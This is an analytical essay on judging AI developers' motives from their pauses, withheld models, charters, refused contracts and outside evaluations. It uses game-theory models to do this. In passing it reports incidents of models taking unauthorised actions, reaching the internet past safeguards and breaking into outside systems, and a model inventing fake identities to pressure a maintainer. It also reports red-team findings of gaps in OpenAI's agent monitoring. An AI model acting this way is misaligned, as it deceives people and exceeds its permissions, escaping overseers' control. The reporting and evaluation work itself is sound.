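If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, that range runs from 33% to about 78%.

Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to work safely, which takes effect only if both agree. A team can refuse openly, promise and cheat, or promise and keep its word. Some teams that keep their word also punish cheats by slowing them down, though this also slows the punishers somewhat. These punishers work safely only with a partner that has promised, so their promise is conditional.

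When the risk of disaster was low, teams that openly refused to promise safe work and cut corners took over. In the lower part of the dangerous range, teams that punished broken promises took over instead. At higher risks, teams mostly worked safely without promising anything. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. By contrast, punishing all careless work, whether or not the team had promised to be safe, suppressed risk-taking even where both teams would have gained from it. Letting teams refuse without a penalty also gives those that intend to race less reason to lie about it.

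The promises worked less well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much as the cheat, and some teams that promised and cheated survived. AI companies are in this situation. They can criticise a competitor but usually can't slow it down, though a chip supplier or a government could.

The model leaves out much that matters for judging AI developers. It has only two teams and a short race, and a team can tell after one round that its partner has cheated. Real developers may get only one decisive race, with no chance to copy what worked in earlier ones. The disaster in the model also ruins only the careless team. If a disaster would harm everyone, the finding that cutting corners is fine at low risk no longer holds.

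### Charters, contracts and laws

A company can give someone other than its managers power over its promises. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under version 3 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which can't veto them. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. That rule is part of the same policy, so the board could remove it.

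When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without their consent. Mowshowitz sees little reason to rely on the trust, given its membership and what Anthropic has done so far. An earlier critic, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, considers both the trust and the board weak and open to investor influence.

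Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A charter is good evidence of a developer's motives mainly when the people it empowers have overruled management on something expensive and the decision has stood.

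Han and colleagues suggest that developers could make safety agreements through ordinary legal contracts, which courts can enforce. They think this would need much less legal machinery than the Windfall Clause, a proposal that companies agree in advance to share enormous AI profits with society. A greedy developer that meant to keep all its profits would have more to lose by signing such a clause than one that raced out of fear. But a court can collect only what a company has, and only while the company obeys the court. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also break competition law.

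Laws also bind rivals, which removes the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's codes of practice already require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its own policy helped shape such rules. If so, a promise it later withdrew contributed to rules it can't withdraw by itself.

How long a rule lasts depends on who made it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. Seventeen months later, he created a voluntary review of new models (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). A state law is harder to remove than an executive order, though Congress can override it.

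In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. A greedy leader would lose more under such a statute than a frightened one, and Anthropic's board couldn't amend it. But asking for a law is much easier than obeying one, and the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. An observer can test the accusation by comparing the amendments the company sought with the principles its chief executive published.

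## Reading pauses, withheld models and refused business

A developer that delays its next model, keeps a finished one off the market or turns down a contract gives something up immediately, whether or not a law follows. Slowing down is the most direct test of greed, because a greedy developer wants a lead more than anything else. Suppose each month of lead is worth $5 billion in profit to any developer, and a greedy one values the power it expects to gain over others at another $10 billion. A month's halt then costs the security-seeker $5 billion and the greedy developer $15 billion. If a reputation for restraint is worth $10 billion to each, only the security-seeker will stop.

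Turning away a customer worth $5 billion costs a greedy developer and a security-seeking one the same, unless the money would have extended their lead over competitors. Lost revenue is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's motives than a lost lead.

An observer who hears of a pause can ask:

- How long did it last, and who decided when it ended?
- What stopped, and what carried on? A company can postpone one training run while its researchers improve the methods for the next.
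- Did the lead over the nearest rival shrink?
- Could anyone outside the company check?
- What else would explain it? A shortage of chips, a share sale, a court case or an accident could make a greedy developer do the same thing.

For years, observers had no cases to which they could apply these questions. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to stop training their largest models for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that tens of thousands of people signed the letter and no lab paused. In a forecasting question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. In 2026 observers had several cases to study, most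 of them from Anthropic.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. The company decided not to release the model to the public. About 40 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), and by 2 June the number was about 150, in more than 15 countries. A week later Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

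If Anthropic was sincere, it gave up two months of sales because criminals could have used the model to break into almost anything. It also gave access to Google, a direct competitor, which a developer obsessed with its lead would be reluctant to do.

A company may withhold a model out of self-interest, because calling it too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and the Fudan analysts also think Anthropic's warnings support its brand. A company short of chips might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone anyway, in which case restricting it would have lost the company little revenue.

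But both readings are about sales. Keeping a model from the public doesn't slow a developer that still uses it internally, and a developer that wants a decisive lead might prefer to keep its best model for its own researchers. The restriction would be much better evidence of good motives if Anthropic had also kept the model out of its own capability research. It did something closer to that in November, when it paused the full internal deployment of a frontier model and the public release of several others, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). The article doesn't give the internal model's name or the length of the pause.

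### Stopping after an accident

In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It later revealed that it had responded by stopping outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopping its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. For several weeks it had also halted the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Most of that training had resumed by the time it revealed the pauses, but some high-risk environments were still off, awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

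OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

These pauses are poor evidence of motive, because even a greedy developer doesn't want its agents attacking strangers' computers. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as apparently competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Since the two companies did nearly the same thing for the same reason, we also can't use their pauses to distinguish one from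 the other.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. This is harder to attribute to the accidents than the rest of its response because, according to Nolan, the moves began in April, three months before the disclosures. However, Anthropic lost product sales as a result, and probably not much of its research lead.

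### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which sets it apart from the earlier pauses. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

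Anthropic also moved staff from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security. Dozens had already moved indefinitely, and Nolan reports that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. Smaller-scale research continued.

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

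The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, got a far smaller number. It used its model of how quickly AI will speed up AI research to simulate a six-week delay to a pretraining run while the rest of research and development continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only 2 to 3 days later in the simulation. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

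*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by his colleagues Larsen, Lifland and Westover, gives a reason to expect such small numbers. If a company limits its training runs but keeps discovering better ways to train, the unused discoveries pile up, and it can catch up very quickly once the limit ends. A run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers learned in November and December.

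Amodei and the forecasters could both be right. Customers may get the next model six weeks late, while AI that could give someone a decisive lead arrives only three days late. A greedy developer cares most about the second delay, which is about 3% of a three-month lead. In Kydd's game, at 10% trust, a greedy developer will refuse a first step only if it is worth at least 20% of what comes later. If the value of a lead is roughly proportional to its length, a three-day delay falls far short of that.

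Amodei's essay contained a measure that sounds smaller but could set Anthropic back more. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, or roughly a sixth and a third of a three-month lead. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers lose relatively little by waiting because they can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. However, Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and can end it at any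 time.

There are several less flattering explanations for the six weeks:

- Anthropic had released new frontier models earlier in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had simply reached a natural gap between pretraining runs and would use the chips for later stages of training.
- Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and AiSeek reports one interpretation of the measures as an attempt to look like the leader in AI safety before they did.
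- Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its record stock market listing, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had complained in September that Amodei was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

The shares then rose by about 7% when the market opened. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 7% rise would be worth about $105 billion to its shareholders, so the delay hardly looks like a sacrifice. But a loss counts as evidence if the developer expected it when deciding, and Anthropic may have feared that the shares would fall. Rumours may also have caused the rise. Nolan mentions some from that weekend, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

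The staff moves are the strongest evidence for the sincere reading. A gap between training runs might free people for six weeks, but it wouldn't explain moving them indefinitely or moving senior leaders. The sincere reading would be more plausible if Anthropic had written down the standard it was waiting to meet before it knew whether it would meet it, and if it extended the delay in January after falling short. It would be less plausible if the researchers gradually returned to their old teams once the new Congress was under way.

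Even an honest delay might not predict what Anthropic would do later. Another commenter on the post doesn't expect Amodei to fake a pause until perhaps the last few months before superintelligence, because by faking one now he would lose trust and gain very little. A patient greedy developer would avoid faking one now for the same reason.

Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has had its decisions forced by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

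### Business refused over limits on use

Anthropic's most costly refusal was to the US Defense Department. Anthropic won a contract with the department in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model allowed to run on the government's classified networks. Anthropic barred the government from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

When the contract came up for renewal in early 2026, the department asked Anthropic to remove those limits, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign strategic competitors, according to Fudan University. Anthropic went to court, arguing that the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

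At first Anthropic was risking a contract with a ceiling of $200 million, which is not much for a company that investors valued at $965 billion three months later. The designation made refusal far more expensive, and Anthropic sued instead of giving way. That second decision is the better evidence, because by then it knew roughly what it stood to lose. (A plaintiff has reason to estimate its losses generously, so "billions" may be high.)

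The Fudan analysts see the dispute as part of how Anthropic presents itself, with its two limits as evidence that it is responsible. The dispute probably did help with customers and recruits who distrust the Pentagon. A greedy company might also refuse because it wants power for itself and does not want a government to decide how to use its models.

Foreign observers have less reason than Americans to be reassured by the refusal. The limit on surveillance protects only Americans, and Anthropic was still willing to sell the department a great deal, including help with strategic planning and intelligence analysis. The limit on autonomous weapons should reassure foreign governments more, though a state could use AI to dominate others while humans still decide when to fire.

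Other developers took the business. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". So, unlike with the training pauses, leading developers responded differently to a similar customer. But a security-seeking company that trusts its government, or that fears China more than the Pentagon, could sign in good conscience. An observer would also need to read the contracts, in case some of the eight kept limits of their own.

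### Why a security-seeker may refuse to stop alone

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In June it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if outsiders could verify that other developers at or near the frontier had slowed down. It argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to decide what to do next.

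Critics noticed that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale three days before and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after. The technology analyst Holger Mueller asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or slow its competitors to make room for itself. "We expect that we would" is also a weak promise, and few people thought its condition was likely to be met.

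A security-seeker still has a good argument against stopping alone. In the payoff tables at the start, holding back while the rival races is the worst outcome for both types. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post puts rough numbers on Anthropic's case. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does, it would expect to make the world more dangerous by dropping out.

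A greedy developer could say the same, and every lab can believe that it is the careful one. The 80% and 60% figures also leave out how the company's own racing affects everyone else. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Kokotajlo, whose group wants the United States and China to agree on a temporary pause, told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers".

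A lone pause is therefore much stronger evidence that a developer is security-seeking than the lack of one is that it is greedy. For example, an observer might think a developer has a 40% chance of being security-seeking, and that a security-seeking developer would have a 10% chance of pausing alone for a meaningful time, compared with 2% for a greedy one. Seeing such a pause would raise the observer's estimate that the developer is security-seeking from 40% to about 77%, while not seeing one would lower it only to about 38%.

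How much a refusal to pause should lower trust depends on the size of the company's lead. A company two weeks ahead would lose first place if it stopped for a month, but one a year ahead could stop for three months and still be comfortably in front. If the company with the longer lead refuses even a three-month pause, trust in it should fall further, because fear of being overtaken is a poor excuse.

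### The antitrust obstacle to joint pauses

A joint pause would remove the security-seeker's main reason not to pause, but it might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

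Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that the association's ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, the court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

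In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on that model. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause similar work until the model's developer had dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in legal risk and in what an observer could learn from them.

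| Version | Legal risk, following Felstead | What taking part shows about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | A good deal, if the pause costs it some of its lead |
| Developers agree to pause together | High | Less, since a greedy developer may prefer this to a general race |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower, but still real | About the same, though cheating is easier to catch |
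| A law requires it | Mostly gone | Almost nothing, since everyone has to obey |

Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement. This legal risk gives a security-seeking developer a real reason to stay out of a joint pause, and a greedy developer can cite the same risk as a respectable excuse.

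How a developer responds to legal obstacles to coordination is more informative than whether it mentions them. It could ask the Justice Department for guidance on safety agreements, or press Congress for a law that names the capabilities at which all developers must stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) said that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, and that "pacing" did not mean halting training. More than 1,100 employees of four leading developers had already signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI down if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

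Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, thinks Amodei's September call for a slowdown was designed to fail. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed it, but the White House pushed back. A developer loses nothing by asking for a slowdown if it is confident that the government will refuse.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed a more specific joint limit. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but show how easily a company could game it. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable, so someone independent would have to inspect the training. Proposing such a limit is better evidence of a developer's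 motives if its own next model would be the first to break it.

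## Reading outside access and disclosure

An observer has to look inside a company to know whether it has kept to a limit on training. With budgets, promises and pauses, an observer can only infer a developer's motives from what it gave up. An outsider with access to the company's records can check some facts directly, such as whether a training run stopped. Access can therefore be informative even if the developer grants it without giving anything up, as long as a damaging fact would have come out.

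Suppose a greedy developer's files contain evidence of its plans. Evaluators have a 60% chance of finding it and, if they do, a 50% chance of being able to publish it. The greedy developer will then get a clean report 70% of the time, while a security-seeking developer always gets one. An observer who starts out 40% confident that a developer is security-seeking should be only 49% confident after a clean report. If both chances were 90%, a clean report would raise the observer's confidence to 78%.

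### When silence is telling

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why people who could prove good news may be unable to hide bad news. Suppose each AI developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Each can publish its score for free, nobody can fake one, and everyone wants to look as safe as possible. If none published, outsiders would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The average among the silent would then be 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish, and outsiders can assume the worst about any developer that stays silent.

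The argument requires outsiders to know that the developer has a score. A developer that never ran the test has no result to hide, so one that fears a low score has a reason not to run it. Publishing must also reveal little of value to competitors. If a test report would show them something worth 10 points to the developer, it will publish only if its score is more than 10 points above the average outsiders assume for silent developers. Developers scoring below 20 then stay silent, and outsiders assume that they average 10. If the report would reveal something worth 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent. At 50 points, nobody publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

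A company's silence is therefore most informative when the missing fact is easy to check and useless to competitors. The size of a safety team nearly meets both conditions, but only one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey gave a figure. Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that more would answer, so perhaps few customers or investors think worse of a company for not answering.

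A developer can publish facts related to its motive, such as how it divides its compute or who may give orders to its most capable models. But no document proves the motive itself, and some of those facts would help a rival.

### Ding's model of warnings and rivals

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own AI. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But because dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, a competitor may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Competitors do react to signs of progress elsewhere. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough.

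The model has two laboratories, A and B, and three steps:

1. A learns whether its tests have produced solid evidence of a danger, and whether its own research is advanced. It also learns the cost k of preparing a warning, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.
2. If A has evidence, it either warns the public or stays silent. A warning proves the danger but doesn't reveal how advanced A is. Without evidence, A can only stay silent.
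3. B sees whether A has issued a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

A warning is worth b − k to A if B doesn't react. The benefit b includes any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity, as well as A's own benefit from a lower risk of accidents. If B speeds up, A loses a further K. This loss is 3 if A is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.

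B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, speeding up reduces B's payoff by 3, or by 6 once a warning has confirmed the danger. If B speeds up after a warning, it therefore gains a net 4 if A is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't, so it should speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced.

If B speeds up after a fraction x of warnings, A will warn whenever k is below b − Kx. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced. With b at 4, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often if B never sped up in response, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones and B would do better to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced laboratories would warn only when k was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and B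 would do better to keep its planned pace.

In the stable outcome, B speeds up after 61% of warnings. This discourages just enough advanced laboratories from issuing warnings to keep their share of warnings at 60%, the level at which B is indifferent between speeding up and not. Advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings, and the others report 28%. If preparing a warning reduces a laboratory's payoff by 3, a less advanced laboratory will issue it, but an advanced one with the same evidence won't.

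A government might try to get more warnings by paying for them. The table shows what happens in Ding's example as the outside reward rises. The last row compares the risk of an accident with the risk if nobody could issue warnings.

| | No reward | Reward of 1.725 | Reward of 3.25 | Reward of 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings that advanced laboratories report | 3% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
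| Dangerous findings that other laboratories report | 5% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings after which B speeds up | 11% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60% | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Change in accident risk, percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

A larger reward persuades more laboratories to warn, including advanced ones. The advanced laboratories' share of warnings would rise above 60% if B didn't change its behaviour, so B speeds up more often until the share is back at 60%. Above a reward of 1.725, each increase makes the world less safe, and above 4.2 the world would be safer if nobody could issue warnings. An official who counted warnings and checked that they were accurate would still think the reward was working well.

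In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if laboratories get no outside reward for issuing them. A laboratory then issues a warning only because it would suffer from an accident too, so it must expect the warning to prevent more harm than a faster rival would cause.

Ding also lets laboratories report dangerous findings to defenders privately, without B finding out. In the example with a reward of 3.25, suppose a private report gives two-thirds of the protection of a public one. B then speeds up in response to only 8% of public warnings, because advanced laboratories would switch to private reports if it did so more often. Those laboratories report 31% of their dangerous findings instead of 18%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

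All laboratories in this model are equally greedy, so the advanced ones report a smaller share of their dangerous findings only because they are ahead. Suppose we add a greedy laboratory that isn't advanced but is as unwilling to be chased as an advanced security-seeking one, so that K is 3 for both. Facing the same rival, each would report 18% of its dangerous findings, and an observer couldn't tell from their reporting which was greedy.

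Fear of helping a rival is a weaker excuse for secrecy when a developer is very far ahead. Ding assumes that B can still catch up. If B can't, news of A's progress would discourage B from investing, and A would have no competitive reason to hide a danger.

### What makes access worth having

An outside evaluator can work like Ding's private channel, by checking sensitive evidence without passing it to rivals. Brundage suggests using neutral auditors to confirm that a developer's claims are true without publishing everything behind them. The public then has to trust the auditor, and how far it can do so depends on the terms:

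- **Who picks the evaluator?** A company that chooses its own can avoid a hostile one, or decline to invite a critic back.
- **Who pays?** An evaluator that needs the company's money has a reason to please it.
- **What can the evaluator inspect?** A test of one model is no help if the worrying evidence is in another model, or in an email.
- **Who decides whether to publish?** A company with a veto can bury a bad report.
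- **Who can cut the text?** A company can leave a conclusion standing and remove the evidence that would let anyone check it.

In 2026 evaluators worked under quite different terms.

| Evaluation | What outsiders could examine | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, on the speed of AI research | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 staff interviews | The conclusions, without most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
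| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the monitoring of AI agents | Code, settings, internal documents and about a dozen staff interviews | A public post, while the 61-page report stayed internal |
| The UK AI Security Institute, on model behaviour | Models that companies agree to let it test | Some of the results |

#### METR at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that counted companies' safety frameworks, spent 11 weeks from August to October examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't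 have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, more than METR had expected. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text.

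METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used that right to remove more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators had kept the right to disclose this and to say whether their findings depended on the missing evidence. If they hadn't, readers might have thought the published evidence was complete.

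Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is close to the problem in Ding's model, and the reason would make sense for either type, since a security-seeking developer wouldn't want to speed up a race it fears and a greedy one would want to keep its methods to itself. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

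A company's formal rights over an outside review can be a poor guide to how it will use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal report in an earlier and much smaller exercise, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2025) reviewed a report on the risk of AI sabotage and judged Anthropic's redactions of that report justified on balance. Anthropic may have had less to protect in those cases, so its restraint doesn't show how it would treat a report full of research secrets.

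In October Anthropic promised broader access. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can have certain categories of information removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate.

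#### How independent the evaluators are

METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, but it needs the companies' permission for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the study of research speed, a METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

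METR has still been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic, publicly. In May METR (2026) published its view that the evidence in an Anthropic risk report was inadequate, although it agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It had also caught Anthropic counting a missing survey answer as a "no". So the criticism that METR is too friendly seems overstated, but the criticism that it lacks authority is right. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

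Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. If experts don't agree on what counts as proof, outsiders need to see the evidence and argue about it. This is a stronger objection to Anthropic's redactions than any doubt about METR's honesty, since two honest evaluators could interpret the same hidden data differently.

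In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the report. He also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Complying with a subpoena shows nothing about a company's motives, but the files it hands over might show a good deal about them.

Developers have an honest reason to limit access, because secrets can leak through evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach its internal data through an opening it had left by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses.

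#### Two outsiders at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. The testers had access to the company's codebase, the monitor's configuration and internal documents, according to Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

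The full report went only to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. METR described the exercise as a pilot of deep access, not an attempt at full public transparency. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed account of the weaknesses could help someone exploit them. But the public can't tell how serious the weaknesses were or whether OpenAI has repaired them.

The exercise is better evidence of competence than of motive, because a greedy developer also needs obedient agents and might welcome two experts looking for gaps.

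#### The UK AI Security Institute

A government body can avoid depending on companies for money. British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, but it had no legal power to make companies hand over their models when the government founded it in 2023. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models, so readers couldn't use the results to compare developers. The institute has since named models in some published results.

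Bot Mutiny reports, from Anthropic's own account, that during one of the institute's tests Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the incident, though the institute's involvement would have made it hard to keep secret.

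A government evaluator has interests of its own, and may want to attract AI companies to its country or use their models for defence. A foreign rival may also not believe its reports. The institute and METR aren't entirely separate sources of assurance, because the institute helps fund METR.

### What access can show about motive

Letting evaluators in is a weak signal if every developer does it. For one METR report on the risks of AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all allowed tests of their internal models and shared non-public evidence, so an observer can't tell the four apart by their willingness to take part. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's statement that the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

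Employee-like access for outside evaluators separates greedy from security-seeking developers a little better. All the companies that signed the White House accord accepted the idea of outside evaluators, and Altman praised Amodei's proposal to embed them, but IT之家 reported that OpenAI had announced no plan of its own by 19 October. Anthropic had gone first, although it was also about to sell shares and was devoting much of its investor presentation to its safety measures. A greedy company in that position might also have given evaluators access, provided it could keep them away from anything that revealed its plans.

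Most of the access in 2026 concerned whether AI systems behave as their developers intend and how fast they are improving, which are questions of competence and conduct. To learn about motive, evaluators would need to examine things like who can direct the most capable internal models, whether anyone has trained a model to secretly serve a particular leader, and what the company plans to do with a lead over its competitors.

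The split between capability and safety research would also help. METR had planned to check it at Anthropic, but the company dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the 6% it reported in September. Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive, so the decision doesn't prove that the true figure was embarrassing. But of everything METR set out to examine, this figure had the clearest bearing on motive.

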